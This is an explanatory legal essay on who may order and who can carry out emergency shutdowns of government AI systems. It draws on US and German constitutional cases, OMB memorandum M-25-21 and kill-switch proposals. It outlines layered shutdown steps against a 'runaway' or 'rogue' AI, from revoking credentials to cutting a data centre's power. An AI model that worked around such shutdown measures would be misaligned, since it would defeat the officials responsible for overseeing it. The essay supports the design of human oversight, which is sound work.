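# Who May Order a Government AI System Shut Down: Constitutional and Legal Authority for Emergency Override

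## What an emergency override is, and the difference between ordering one and carrying it out

Governments use artificial intelligence to check benefit claims, search police records, sift intelligence and plan military operations. An emergency override is an order or act outside normal procedures that stops, restricts or takes control of such a system while it is running. For example, a police chief might tell staff to switch off a face-matching program immediately because it has started misidentifying people. A planned upgrade or a decision to let a contract run out is not an override.

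A government AI system is any AI system that a public body uses for its own work, whether it owns or rents the system. The supplier is the company that develops or hosts the model, which is the trained program that turns a question or a camera image into an answer. The supplier's machines may be in another city or country.

Newspapers and legislators mostly call an emergency override a "kill switch". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji) in November 2026. The paper describes a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants already use standardised kill switches.

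AI has no single equivalent. In September 2026, the journalist Peter Hall asked several researchers about this for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, and their answers seem to conflict. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought the switch metaphor itself was the problem, because so many interconnected technologies lie behind any one service. Much depends on the situation they have in mind, and Vermeer agrees that stopping AI worldwide would be close to impossible. Most government systems are probably among the easier ones to stop, since some office bought them and some technician knows where they run, but it is harder to work out who is allowed to stop them.

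### The forms an override can take

| Form | A plain example | Who usually has the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the model's output | A benefits office holds back every letter the model drafts | The office's technical staff, or the supplier |
| Cutting off users | A police force suspends all logins to a face-matching tool | Whoever administers the accounts |
| Restricting a function | A public hospital lets a tool go on summarising notes but stops it ranking patients | Whoever can change the settings, often the supplier |
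| Reverting to manual work or an older version | Tax clerks go back to checking returns by hand | The agency, if enough staff still know the job |
| Cutting network or power | A technician unplugs the server | The operator of the building or data centre |
| Taking control | State engineers log in to a company's system and run it themselves | Officials with the passwords and the skill |

To take control of another party's system, the state needs what lawyers call a step-in power, which is the legal power to operate or alter that system. Taking control is the most intrusive entry in the table, and it demands the most of the state, which has to know how to run the system.

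Any of these can be narrow or broad. A power cut can hit one chip or a whole data centre, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, and a broader cut causes more collateral disruption. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But a narrow order works only if the operator can identify its targets. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and because the company could not check nationality at scale, everyone lost access, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts.

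Who carries out an emergency override depends on its form. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps for responding to a runaway AI system and names who takes each one. The developer and the deployer (the organisation using the model) monitor the system. The developer or a cloud provider revokes credentials, and the developer shuts down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can shut the facility, network companies can cut its connections and, last, the utility can cut its electricity, which is the least precise and most costly step. An order to the wrong actor achieves little. For example, a utility can't switch off one function of a benefits system, and a developer may be unable to stop a copy running on hardware it doesn't control.

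### Why a government's own AI is a special case

A regulator can order a bank to stop an AI system that fails, but when a welfare ministry's system fails, the office that would give the order and the office that would receive it belong to the same state and sometimes answer to the same minister. The state is also bound by rules that it writes and can loosen for itself. It can govern suppliers through its purchases, without passing a law. According to an item in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech*, federal procurement can impose the licensing requirement that a new American executive order on AI disclaims.

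A lawmaker who orders a shutdown may have no direct means of carrying it out. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the agency can close its own accounts and stop sending data, but it needs the supplier's help for a more selective intervention. TechTarget advises technology managers to consider putting powers of intervention into vendor contracts before any regulation requires them. An opinion article in CyberScoop questions whether any foreign government would want American AI agents if the companies behind them had to maintain a remote kill switch. This concern supports the article's case against kill-switch legislation, but it applies to any state that rents its AI from abroad, with or without a new law.

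ConstitutionNet's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions* lists keeping essential public services working among the usual purposes of constitutional emergency provisions, but an override may interrupt those services. If a model decides which benefit payments go out and nobody remembers how to make those decisions by hand, people go unpaid when it is switched off. The person who orders the stop has to weigh the harm from a faulty system against the harm from having no system, and the answer depends heavily on whether the agency maintained a manual procedure.

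### Declared authority and operational authority

Declared authority is a named office's power, under a constitution, statute or rule, to order an override. Operational authority is the permission and practical ability to carry one out at the controls when it is needed. One person may have both in a small office, but in a large government different people tend to hold them.

Imagine a city that runs its traffic lights with an AI system. At 2 a.m. the system turns all the lights on the road to the main hospital red and keeps them red. A state statute lets the mayor suspend any automated system that endangers life, but the mayor is asleep. A night engineer in the control room can see the fault and has the password that would return the lights to their old fixed timer.

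What happens next depends on her standing instructions. If they let her go back to the timer whenever the system misbehaves, she has operational authority, and the ambulances wait a minute or two. If they reserve that step for the mayor, she has the ability without the permission, the mayor has the power without the password, and until somebody answers a phone nobody has operational authority at all. She could act anyway. She might be right about the lights and still lose her job, and people who know this hesitate. (The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig faced a question of the same kind in 2010.)

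An override can also fail because the engineer refuses a manager's order. *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes such a refusal in San Francisco in 2008, though it involved an ordinary computer network rather than AI. Childs was the principal engineer of the fibre-optic network that connected the city's departments, and from the spring of 2007 he alone had administrative access to it. His manager knew that this made him a single point of failure, but wanted the network finished and feared that a confrontation would slow the work. In February 2008 the manager told Childs to share access with a colleague and then to hand over the passwords. Childs refused both times. He had also stored the network's settings in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so a power cut, or an attempt to reset the passwords, would have taken core equipment offline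 until he reloaded the settings in person.

The law had not changed. The city owned the network, and its managers had every right to give the order. Operational authority had moved to Childs because his superiors tolerated it for a year. Cutting the power would have wrecked the service the managers were trying to recover. Childs finally gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, at a jailhouse meeting that CRN's *SF 'Network Hijacker' Has Bail Plea Rejected* describes. A jury convicted him of denying computer services to an authorised user, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay more than $1.4 million. The courts could punish him for withholding the passwords, but that was no substitute for having another employee who knew them.

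Some legislators now address ordering an override and carrying it out in separate clauses. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill of July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Colgan and colleagues, who write about cutting a data centre's electricity, complain that current proposals still focus on who should decide and neglect how the decision would be carried out.

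### Five questions for every case

1. What triggers the power? In the traffic example, a danger to life.
2. Who may order the override? The mayor.
3. Who must execute it? The night engineer, or the supplier if she can't get in.
4. How long does the order last? The statute might say 24 hours, unless the city council extends it.
5. Who reviews it? The council afterwards, or a court if somebody sues.

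Four of the five questions are old. In the final report of the International Law Association's committee on human rights in emergencies, one of the six sections covers thresholds, declaration and notification, duration, and control. Horváth, in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (2025), found similar topics in the constitutions that deal with emergencies most fully, which define the circumstances, give roles to the head of state, the parliament and the government, and regulate duration and extension. Neither list has a separate item for the person who carries out the order. Perhaps constitution-writers assumed that soldiers and officials would obey orders and know how to carry them out.

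With AI, officials may need to know who can carry out an override before they order one. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a given switch the "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. They argue that before issuing an order, an official may have to find out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them. Afterwards, someone has to check that it worked. That is a lot to find out during an emergency, which is a good reason to settle most of it in advance.

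Klaassen and Frazier (2026) report in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that, after a summer of "rogue" AI incidents, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Lawmakers want kill switches, but it remains "dangerously unclear" who triggers them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. Who triggers them is the second question above, and when their use is justified is the first. The order itself has to specify the form and breadth of the shutdown, since "stop the system" could mean anything from disabling one login to shutting down a data centre. Klaassen and Frazier start from the lawmakers' side, while CSET's explainer starts from the machine and works back to the person who can stop it. A workable rule needs to identify both the person who may order a shutdown and the person who can carry it out, who will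 often be different people.

Someone has to decide that the trigger for an emergency override has occurred. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to judge when a shutdown is warranted, potentially before they had all the information. Colgan and colleagues found that an ordinary shutdown can fail because people cannot agree quickly enough that the system has crossed the threshold. A standing power avoids this problem because its holder can use it at any time, without a declared emergency, but it is also easier to misuse. Yet a formal trigger offers less protection than it seems to, since the International Law Association found that states have taken emergency measures both with and without declaring an emergency.

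How an override should be reviewed depends on how long it lasts. An override with no end date becomes permanent policy that nobody adopted in the normal way. ICNL's *International Legal Framework Governing Public Health Emergencies*, written for epidemics, calls for prompt and periodic review by the legislature and an effective remedy for the people affected. That suits a stop lasting weeks, but a ten-minute stop is over before any legislature can meet. Review can then only settle blame, compensation and what the engineer should do next time.

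### Which law gives the answer

Four kinds of law can answer these questions, and they rank roughly as follows. A constitution prevails over a statute, which is a law the legislature passes. A statute prevails over a regulation or an executive directive, and an official needs a basis in a statute or the constitution to issue either one. A contract ranks last, since it binds only the parties who signed it and cannot permit what higher law forbids.

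The ranking of laws varies by country. Britain has no single constitutional document, so Acts of Parliament rank highest. In the United States, valid federal law prevails over state law, and European Union law prevails over national law in the fields it covers.

Constitutions often leave the details of emergency powers to lower-ranking law. Of the 40 European constitutions that Horváth compared, two do not mention emergencies and eleven have only short, vague references. Denmark's, for example, lets the king issue provisional laws in an emergency when parliament cannot assemble, but does not define an emergency. Another 21 define at least one emergency regime, and six, including Germany's and Poland's, regulate the subject at length. Emergency powers missing from a constitution may still exist in statute, as with France's *état d'urgence*, which comes from an act of parliament. Some powers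 are not clearly constitutional or legislative, so *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021) uses a third category, "other or ambiguous".

Suppose the city has agreed by contract to give its traffic supplier thirty days' notice before any suspension, but the statute lets the mayor suspend at once. The statute overrides the contract, though the city may owe the supplier money. But a court will confirm this only months later, and the supplier's technician who takes the call at 2 a.m. has the contract in front of him and has probably never read the statute.

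## What constitutions settle: the American steel seizure and the German law on shooting down aircraft

Neither the American nor the German constitution names an official who may shut down a computer, but courts in both countries have ruled on who may take emergency control of other things. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not take over the country's steel mills. Between 2006 and 2013 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that nobody could order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard, and that the defence minister could not decide alone to use the armed forces in a disaster spanning several states. These cases all concern declared authority, and the two courts differ widely on whether one person should hold it.

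### The steel seizure

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a national strike over pay. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer's department did not know how to make steel. As Justice Hugo Black recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Sawyer told the companies' own presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued. The seizure worked because the people who knew how to run the mills cooperated, and a government that took over an AI company's servers would depend on the same kind of cooperation.

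Truman could have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to get the workers back for eighty days, but a Republican Congress had passed that law over his veto and many people considered it anti-labour, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. He relied instead on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

Six of the nine justices ruled against Truman. Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute allowed this seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power when it debated Taft–Hartley. Truman's command of the armed forces in Korea did not allow him to seize private factories at home. The decision came eight weeks after the seizure. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

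### Jackson's categories and two orders to stop an AI system

Lawyers now cite Black's opinion less than the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson wrote that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers", and he sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about them:

1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus all those that Congress can give him.
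2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
3. The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", because he can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set procedures for seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

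Suppose a president orders the immediate shutdown of a fraud-scoring model that a federal benefits agency runs on its own computers. Suppose he separately orders the shutdown of a commercial model that an American company runs on its own servers for hospitals and banks.

| What Congress has done | The agency's own model | The company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the president to stop dangerous AI systems | Lawful, unless the order breaks some other constitutional rule | Lawful in principle, though the company may sue over compensation or its own rights |
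| Said nothing | Probably lawful, since the president is directing his own staff | Doubtful, unless he has a constitutional power of his own, such as repelling an attack |
| Forbidden the order or required a different procedure | Disputed, because it depends on how far Congress may limit his control of officials | Almost certainly unlawful, like the steel seizure |

Real cases would be less clear. If switching off the fraud model also stops pension payments that Congress has required by law, an order that looked like routine administration starts to conflict with a statute. If the agency rents its model, the president can tell the agency to stop using it, but telling the supplier to shut the model down for every customer is an order to a private company, and much closer to Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

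### How a declared emergency unlocks other powers

Few emergency orders rest on the Constitution alone. Congress has written more than a hundred emergency powers into statutes, including wartime powers over communications networks, and most of them are available only after the president declares a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president activates these powers by declaring the emergency, sending the declaration to Congress, publishing it and naming the statutes he means to use. The declaration itself adds no power, so he cannot use it to shut down an AI system unless one of those statutes allows him to.

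The act does not define an emergency, so the president largely decides whether one exists. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents do renew them. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that dozens of emergencies declared under a single statute are still in effect, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

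The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the statute behind those dozens of emergencies. It requires a declared emergency and an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then regulate, block or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In 2025 Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Six justices held in February 2026 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and when Congress has delegated tariff power to presidents, it has done so explicitly and with limits.

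An order forbidding Americans to use a foreign company's AI model would probably survive this ruling, since it resembles the trade bans that presidents have issued under IEEPA for decades. It might still fail because IEEPA exempts personal communications and informational materials. Two federal courts blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok in 2020 on that ground, and the maker of a chatbot could make the same argument. A step-in order, under which federal engineers would run a supplier's servers, would be much harder to fit under "regulate". Congress dealt with confiscation in a separate clause that applies only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and a court would ask why that clause was needed if "regulate" already allowed confiscation.

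Courts will not necessarily read every emergency statute narrowly now, though. Roberts wrote that the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president needs clear authorisation from Congress for an extraordinary power, has no exception for emergencies. He quoted Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", but only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case, and Gorsuch pointed out that they had read other emergency powers generously, for instance when the government cancelled student debt during the pandemic. The three dissenters wanted to give presidents more latitude in foreign affairs. If an AI system were visibly causing harm, courts could well treat a shutdown order more sympathetically than they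 treated tariffs.

A company may also win its case too late. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided. If the president switched off a supplier's model for that long, the supplier might have no customers left.

### May the president decide for a subordinate?

Suppose Congress passes a law under which only the director of the benefits agency may suspend its fraud-scoring model. The director thinks the model is sound, and the president wants it off tonight. He can try to persuade her, or he can fire her. It is unsettled whether he can sign the suspension order himself.

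In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the causes that the statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president must be able to remove commissioners like her at will because they exercise executive power. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld job protections for members of the same commission. The ruling will probably reach other commissions that can sue, make binding rules and decide claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The majority left open whether the same rule applies to the Federal Reserve and to bodies such as the Tax Court.

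The position of the engineer who operates the system, usually a civil servant, is less clear. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, though other precedents still protect them.

*Slaughter* was about firing officials. Supporters of full presidential control argue that the president may also make officials' decisions for them, starting from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one person. Roberts wrote that officers exercise the president's power, not their own, and that a unified executive would be impossible if they could use it against his wishes. If that is right, it seems odd that the president could fire the director for refusing to suspend the model but not suspend it himself. Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, thought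 presidents could now effectively exercise all the powers Congress had given to independent agencies.

Opponents reply that the president must faithfully execute the laws, and that the law naming the director is one of them. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838) the Supreme Court made the postmaster general pay a debt that Congress had ordered him to pay, and rejected the idea that he answered only to the president. Even in *Myers v. United States* (1926), the precedent Roberts relied on most, Chief Justice William Taft wrote that Congress might assign a decision so specifically to one officer that the president's power to overrule her would be open to question, although he could still fire her for it afterwards.

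Kagan took a middle position in *Presidential Administration* (2001), before she became a judge. She argued that when a statute names an executive branch official, courts should presume that the president may direct that official unless Congress has made clear that he may not.

Jackson's categories do not resolve this dispute. A president who ignores a law reserving the decision to the director acts against the will of Congress, which is normally his weakest position. But even then he keeps any powers Congress cannot limit, and under *Slaughter* the removal of subordinates is one of them. Sotomayor, dissenting, observed that *Humphrey's Executor* was the only example Jackson had given of a president in that weakest position.

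*Slaughter* should probably be read narrowly, since the justices decided only the question of removal. But a president who loses the legal argument can still fire officials until one signs the order. In October 1973, Richard Nixon wanted the Watergate special prosecutor dismissed. His attorney general resigned rather than do it, the deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order, all in one evening. An evening is a long time to wait if an AI system is doing damage every minute, and a newly promoted director may not know whom to call.

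So Congress gains mostly delay and publicity by naming an officer. These may matter more when the director wants the system off and the president wants it on. She can stop it before anyone fires her, and he then has to order the restart himself or find someone who will.

### Germany: why the state may not shoot down passengers

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when a man circled over Frankfurt in a stolen motor glider and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. One clause let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop the attack. Only the defence minister, or the minister standing in for him, could give the order. Six people challenged the clause in the constitutional court, arguing that because they flew often, they might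 be aboard such an aircraft.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the clause down on two grounds. The first was federalism. The federal government may send soldiers to help a state in a disaster, but the judges held in 2006 that the soldiers could not use military weapons. The second was that the clause violated the right to life together with human dignity, which the German constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable.

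The argument from dignity starts with the passengers, who can do nothing about their situation. If the state kills them, it uses their deaths as a means of saving people on the ground and so treats them as objects. The judges rejected the argument by the law's defenders that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it remains. They also doubted that anyone on the ground could be sure of the passengers' fate, since a minister would have to decide on patchy reports and under extreme time pressure. According to the legal scholar Oliver Lepsius, the court's answer to whether the Basic Law permits such a provision was "definitely not".

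Dignity barred the order only where innocent people were on board, not where the aircraft carried only the attackers or nobody at all. Stopping an AI system would come close to the prohibition only in extreme cases, such as a ministry cutting the power to a data centre to save more people elsewhere, knowing that this would kill hospital patients. Even then, a court might distinguish between killing someone and withdrawing a service.

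### The cabinet must decide, even in a hurry

The states of Bavaria and Hesse had brought a separate challenge before the court's other senate, or panel, which disagreed with the 2006 ruling on military weapons. The question therefore went to all sixteen judges. In July 2012 they allowed the armed forces to use military weapons inside Germany, but only in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. The ban on shooting down aircraft carrying innocent passengers remained.

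The judges also settled who decides. Where a disaster threatens more than one state, the Basic Law gives the decision to use the armed forces to "the Federal Government", which means the chancellor and the ministers as a body. The 2005 act had let the defence minister decide, in consultation with the interior minister, whenever the cabinet could not act in time, with the cabinet taking its own decision afterwards. In March 2013 the court struck out that fallback. (The Federal Constitutional Court treated the challenge to the shoot-down clause itself as moot, because the 2006 judgment had already made it void.)

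The defence minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, but he has to wait for his cabinet colleagues before using them in a disaster of this kind. A jet airliner crosses Germany in under an hour, so their decision could easily come too late. Parliament cannot restore the minister's power to act alone by ordinary statute and would have to amend the Basic Law.

The cabinet rule applies to soldiers. Otherwise, under the Basic Law, each minister runs his own department within the chancellor's guidelines, so a minister does not need a cabinet vote to switch off the ministry's own AI system.

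### The 2026 law on drones

Drone sightings over German power plants and other critical sites have risen sharply since Russia invaded Ukraine. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), amends the same act to speed up the response. When a single state asks for soldiers to help prevent a disaster, the bill moves the decision from the defence minister personally to the defence ministry, which can delegate it to an official. The ministry must inform the interior ministry at once but need not consult it first. The bill also allows soldiers to fire on an unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The dignity ruling does not prohibit this, since nobody is on board.

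The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the bill on 26 February 2026 with the votes of the governing parties and the far-right AfD (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026). The upper house, which represents the states, let it through on 6 March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026).

The amendment changed only the paragraph on requests from a single state. If a drone threatens a chemical plant in Lower Saxony and the state asks for help, an official in the defence ministry can approve the use of soldiers. If drones threaten both Lower Saxony and neighbouring Bremen, the chancellor and ministers may have to agree first. The amendment adds another legal basis to a set that the research service of the Bundestag (2025) had already criticised as a complex "keyboard" that did not always help the armed forces act effectively.

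The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) records that the parties disagreed about whether the change made responsibility clearer. The governing Christian Democrats said it did. The Greens said the bill pointed partly to the army and partly to the states, so everyone could blame someone else if something went wrong. The Left party argued that the Basic Law does not allow military weapons to be used against drones in this way.

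### One person's speed and a cabinet's legitimacy

Alexander Hamilton, whose essays Roberts quoted at length in *Slaughter*, would have recognized the Greens' complaint. Most American governors in the 1780s could act only with the consent of a council. Hamilton thought this slowed decisions and let governors and councillors blame one another for mistakes. He argued that a single president could act with "secrecy" and "dispatch", and that voters would know whom to blame.

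He was right about speed. In April 2025 Trump raised one of his tariffs on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent and, the next day, to 125 per cent. A cabinet that had to vote on each step would not have moved so fast. But Trump had no power under IEEPA to impose those tariffs, and it took until February 2026 to establish that.

The argument for the German rule is that deploying soldiers at home is dangerous enough to require several people's agreement. German cabinets usually include ministers from more than one party, and the defence minister cannot deploy the army at home because he alone believes there is an emergency. The rule is better at preventing bad orders than at ensuring that necessary orders are given in time.

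For AI systems, whether a collective decision is worth the delay depends mostly on how drastic the override is and how easily someone can undo it. Taking over a company's servers or halting a pension system for a month resembles the steel seizure or a military deployment, and justifies some delay. A ten-minute pause in a fraud model does not need cabinet approval. A collective body can also agree beforehand on the conditions under which one official may give the order, much as the Bundestag did with drones.

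The Bundestag's interior committee doubted that even this was fast enough. It noted that the security services may be unable to protect every site because reaction times are so short. It therefore recommended a resolution asking the government to examine whether companies that run power plants and waterworks could get legal power to repel drones themselves.

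## Civilian agencies in the United States: who can stop an agency's own AI

A federal civilian agency can shut down its own AI system without approval from a cabinet or a court, but it is less clear who inside the agency may do so. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and management for the president, has told agencies when they must stop using an AI system but not who should give the order. Congress has also authorized the Secretary of Homeland Security to make other agencies disconnect computer systems, mainly to deal with hackers and insecure software.

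Suppose a federal benefits agency uses an AI model to spot fraud. On a Friday afternoon a technician installs an update, and at nine that evening the model starts marking thousands of honest claimants as suspected fraudsters. No one has hacked the agency's systems. The payment system automatically holds payments to anyone the model marks, and the next batch goes out at six in the morning.

### Which systems the budget office's rules cover

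OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which officials call M-25-21, is a memorandum of April 2025 to the heads of all executive agencies. It replaced one from the Biden administration. Much of it urges agencies to adopt AI faster, and its strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

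- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

OMB also lists uses it presumes are high-impact. The fraud model fits two of them because it detects fraudulent use of government services and affects whether people keep benefits they already receive. It would still be on the list if a clerk checked its results.

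An official can still argue in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer that the model is not high-impact, for example because investigators use its scores only to decide which files to open first. The Chief AI Officer can reject that argument at any time. Agencies have some reason to make this argument. Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that the federal personnel office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, although OMB's list includes pre-employment screening.

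OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. If the agency's filter used only hand-written rules, such as "hold any payment to an account opened this week," the memorandum would not apply, even though the claimants would lose the same money.

The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system either. Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines such a system mostly by its function. The definition includes systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and secret codes, as well as systems protected at all times by procedures for classified information. Elements of the intelligence community, some of which are in civilian departments such as the Treasury, are exempt from the high-impact rules even for ordinary office software. The memorandum does cover the Defense Department's everyday AI, but weapons have separate rules.

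When OMB consulted the public on the Biden-era memorandum, some commenters feared that an agency would exempt a whole police or immigration system because it served a trivial national security purpose. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that federal law limits the national security label and that agencies should not apply it lightly. That is true, but the agency first decides for itself whether the label applies, and an outsider may never learn of the decision.

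### A duty to stop, with no official named

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and take feedback from users and the public. OMB gave them a year, until April 2026, to document these practices. If a use does not comply, "the agency must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This duty covers only the AI, so the rest of a payment system, for example, can keep running.

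OMB did not say which official at "the agency" decides that a use has failed, which one orders the stop, or how quickly. In late 2023, during the consultation on the Biden-era memorandum, commenters asked OMB to make agencies identify the officer directly responsible for each part of their compliance plans. OMB refused, reasoning that a fixed public list of individuals would cause confusion as staff and duties changed. That is a fair objection to listing names, but a list of job titles would not need updating each time an official left.

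The trigger also fits emergencies poorly. An agency must stop using a model if the agency has skipped a required practice, such as an impact assessment, even if the model is harming no one. A model that is cutting off thousands of people may still be fully compliant, because the agency has tested and assessed it and is monitoring it. A lawyer could argue that Friday's update changed this. Agencies must reassess a system after a "significant modification", which includes an update that changes the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. Friday's update probably qualifies, so if nobody reassessed the model before installing the update, the use stopped being compliant that afternoon. But this argument is more likely to come up in an investigation months later than on the night of the emergency.

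The covering instructions, signed by OMB director Russell Vought, come closer to what the agency needs. They require agencies to have a plan for taking high-impact AI out of use when it performs badly, and to stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. OMB does not require the plan to include a contact's job title or telephone number, though a sensible plan would have both.

It also does not always require an automatic safeguard. Agencies must provide "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". For the fraud model, a fail-safe could be a limit that blocks new holds once there are twice as many as on a normal evening. That limit would have worked on Friday without anyone's permission. Practicability is a reasonable condition, since some systems have no safe state to fall back on.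 Consistency with existing practices is harder to defend as a condition, because an agency that has never had fail-safes can cite their absence as its existing practice.

Since OMB named nobody, declared authority stays with the agency head, who can delegate it. Under the memorandum, all other officials keep their existing powers. The chief information officer may be able to take a system off the network. Every federal information system also needs an authorisation to operate, and the senior official who signed it can withdraw it. Each agency's internal delegations show who can order a shutdown, but an engineer on the night shift may never have seen them.

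The manager who accepted an AI system's risk is the person most likely to decide whether to shut it down. OMB told agency heads to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess, reduce and accept the risks of AI, preferably officials accountable for the programme's results. That manager knows the system and is probably easier to reach than the agency head. But she may be reluctant to act, because the model's fraud savings count among her results and she signed the form accepting the risk.

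Agencies have filled in the details unevenly. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the plans of several agencies. The Department of Homeland Security had its own framework for high-risk systems, while the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. was still writing its procedures. Langevin also cites a 2023 study in which nearly half of federal agencies had not published the required inventories of their AI, although they were demonstrably using machine learning. An agency that has not listed a system is unlikely to have a plan for stopping it.

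### What the Chief AI Officer can do

Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer, who may also be the chief information officer. The officer promotes AI, advises the agency head, tracks high-impact uses and oversees compliance. The one notable decision OMB lets the officer make is to waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system.

To grant a waiver, the officer must consult other relevant officials and determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that the practice would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30days, publish a summary and reassess the waiver each year. The officer may revoke it at any time, but may not delegate the waiver power to subordinates. OMB added two of these controls, the yearly certification and the public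 summaries, in March 2024 in response to complaints that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion.

A Chief AI Officer who wants to stop the fraud model has to use these powers indirectly. If the model runs under a waiver, she can revoke the waiver, which makes the model non-compliant, and the agency must then discontinue it. If a colleague had argued that the model was not high-impact, she can reject that argument, with a similar result. But if the model's required paperwork is complete, under the memorandum she can do little more than advise the agency head. An agency head can explicitly give her the power to stop systems, and some may have done so.

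OMB gave one senior officer the sole power to keep a non-compliant system running, but did not assign anyone the power to stop one. This makes some sense, because stopping a system should be easier than excusing it from safety rules. But stopping a system is easy only if someone knows they are allowed to do it, and an official who is unsure will tend to ask a superior first.

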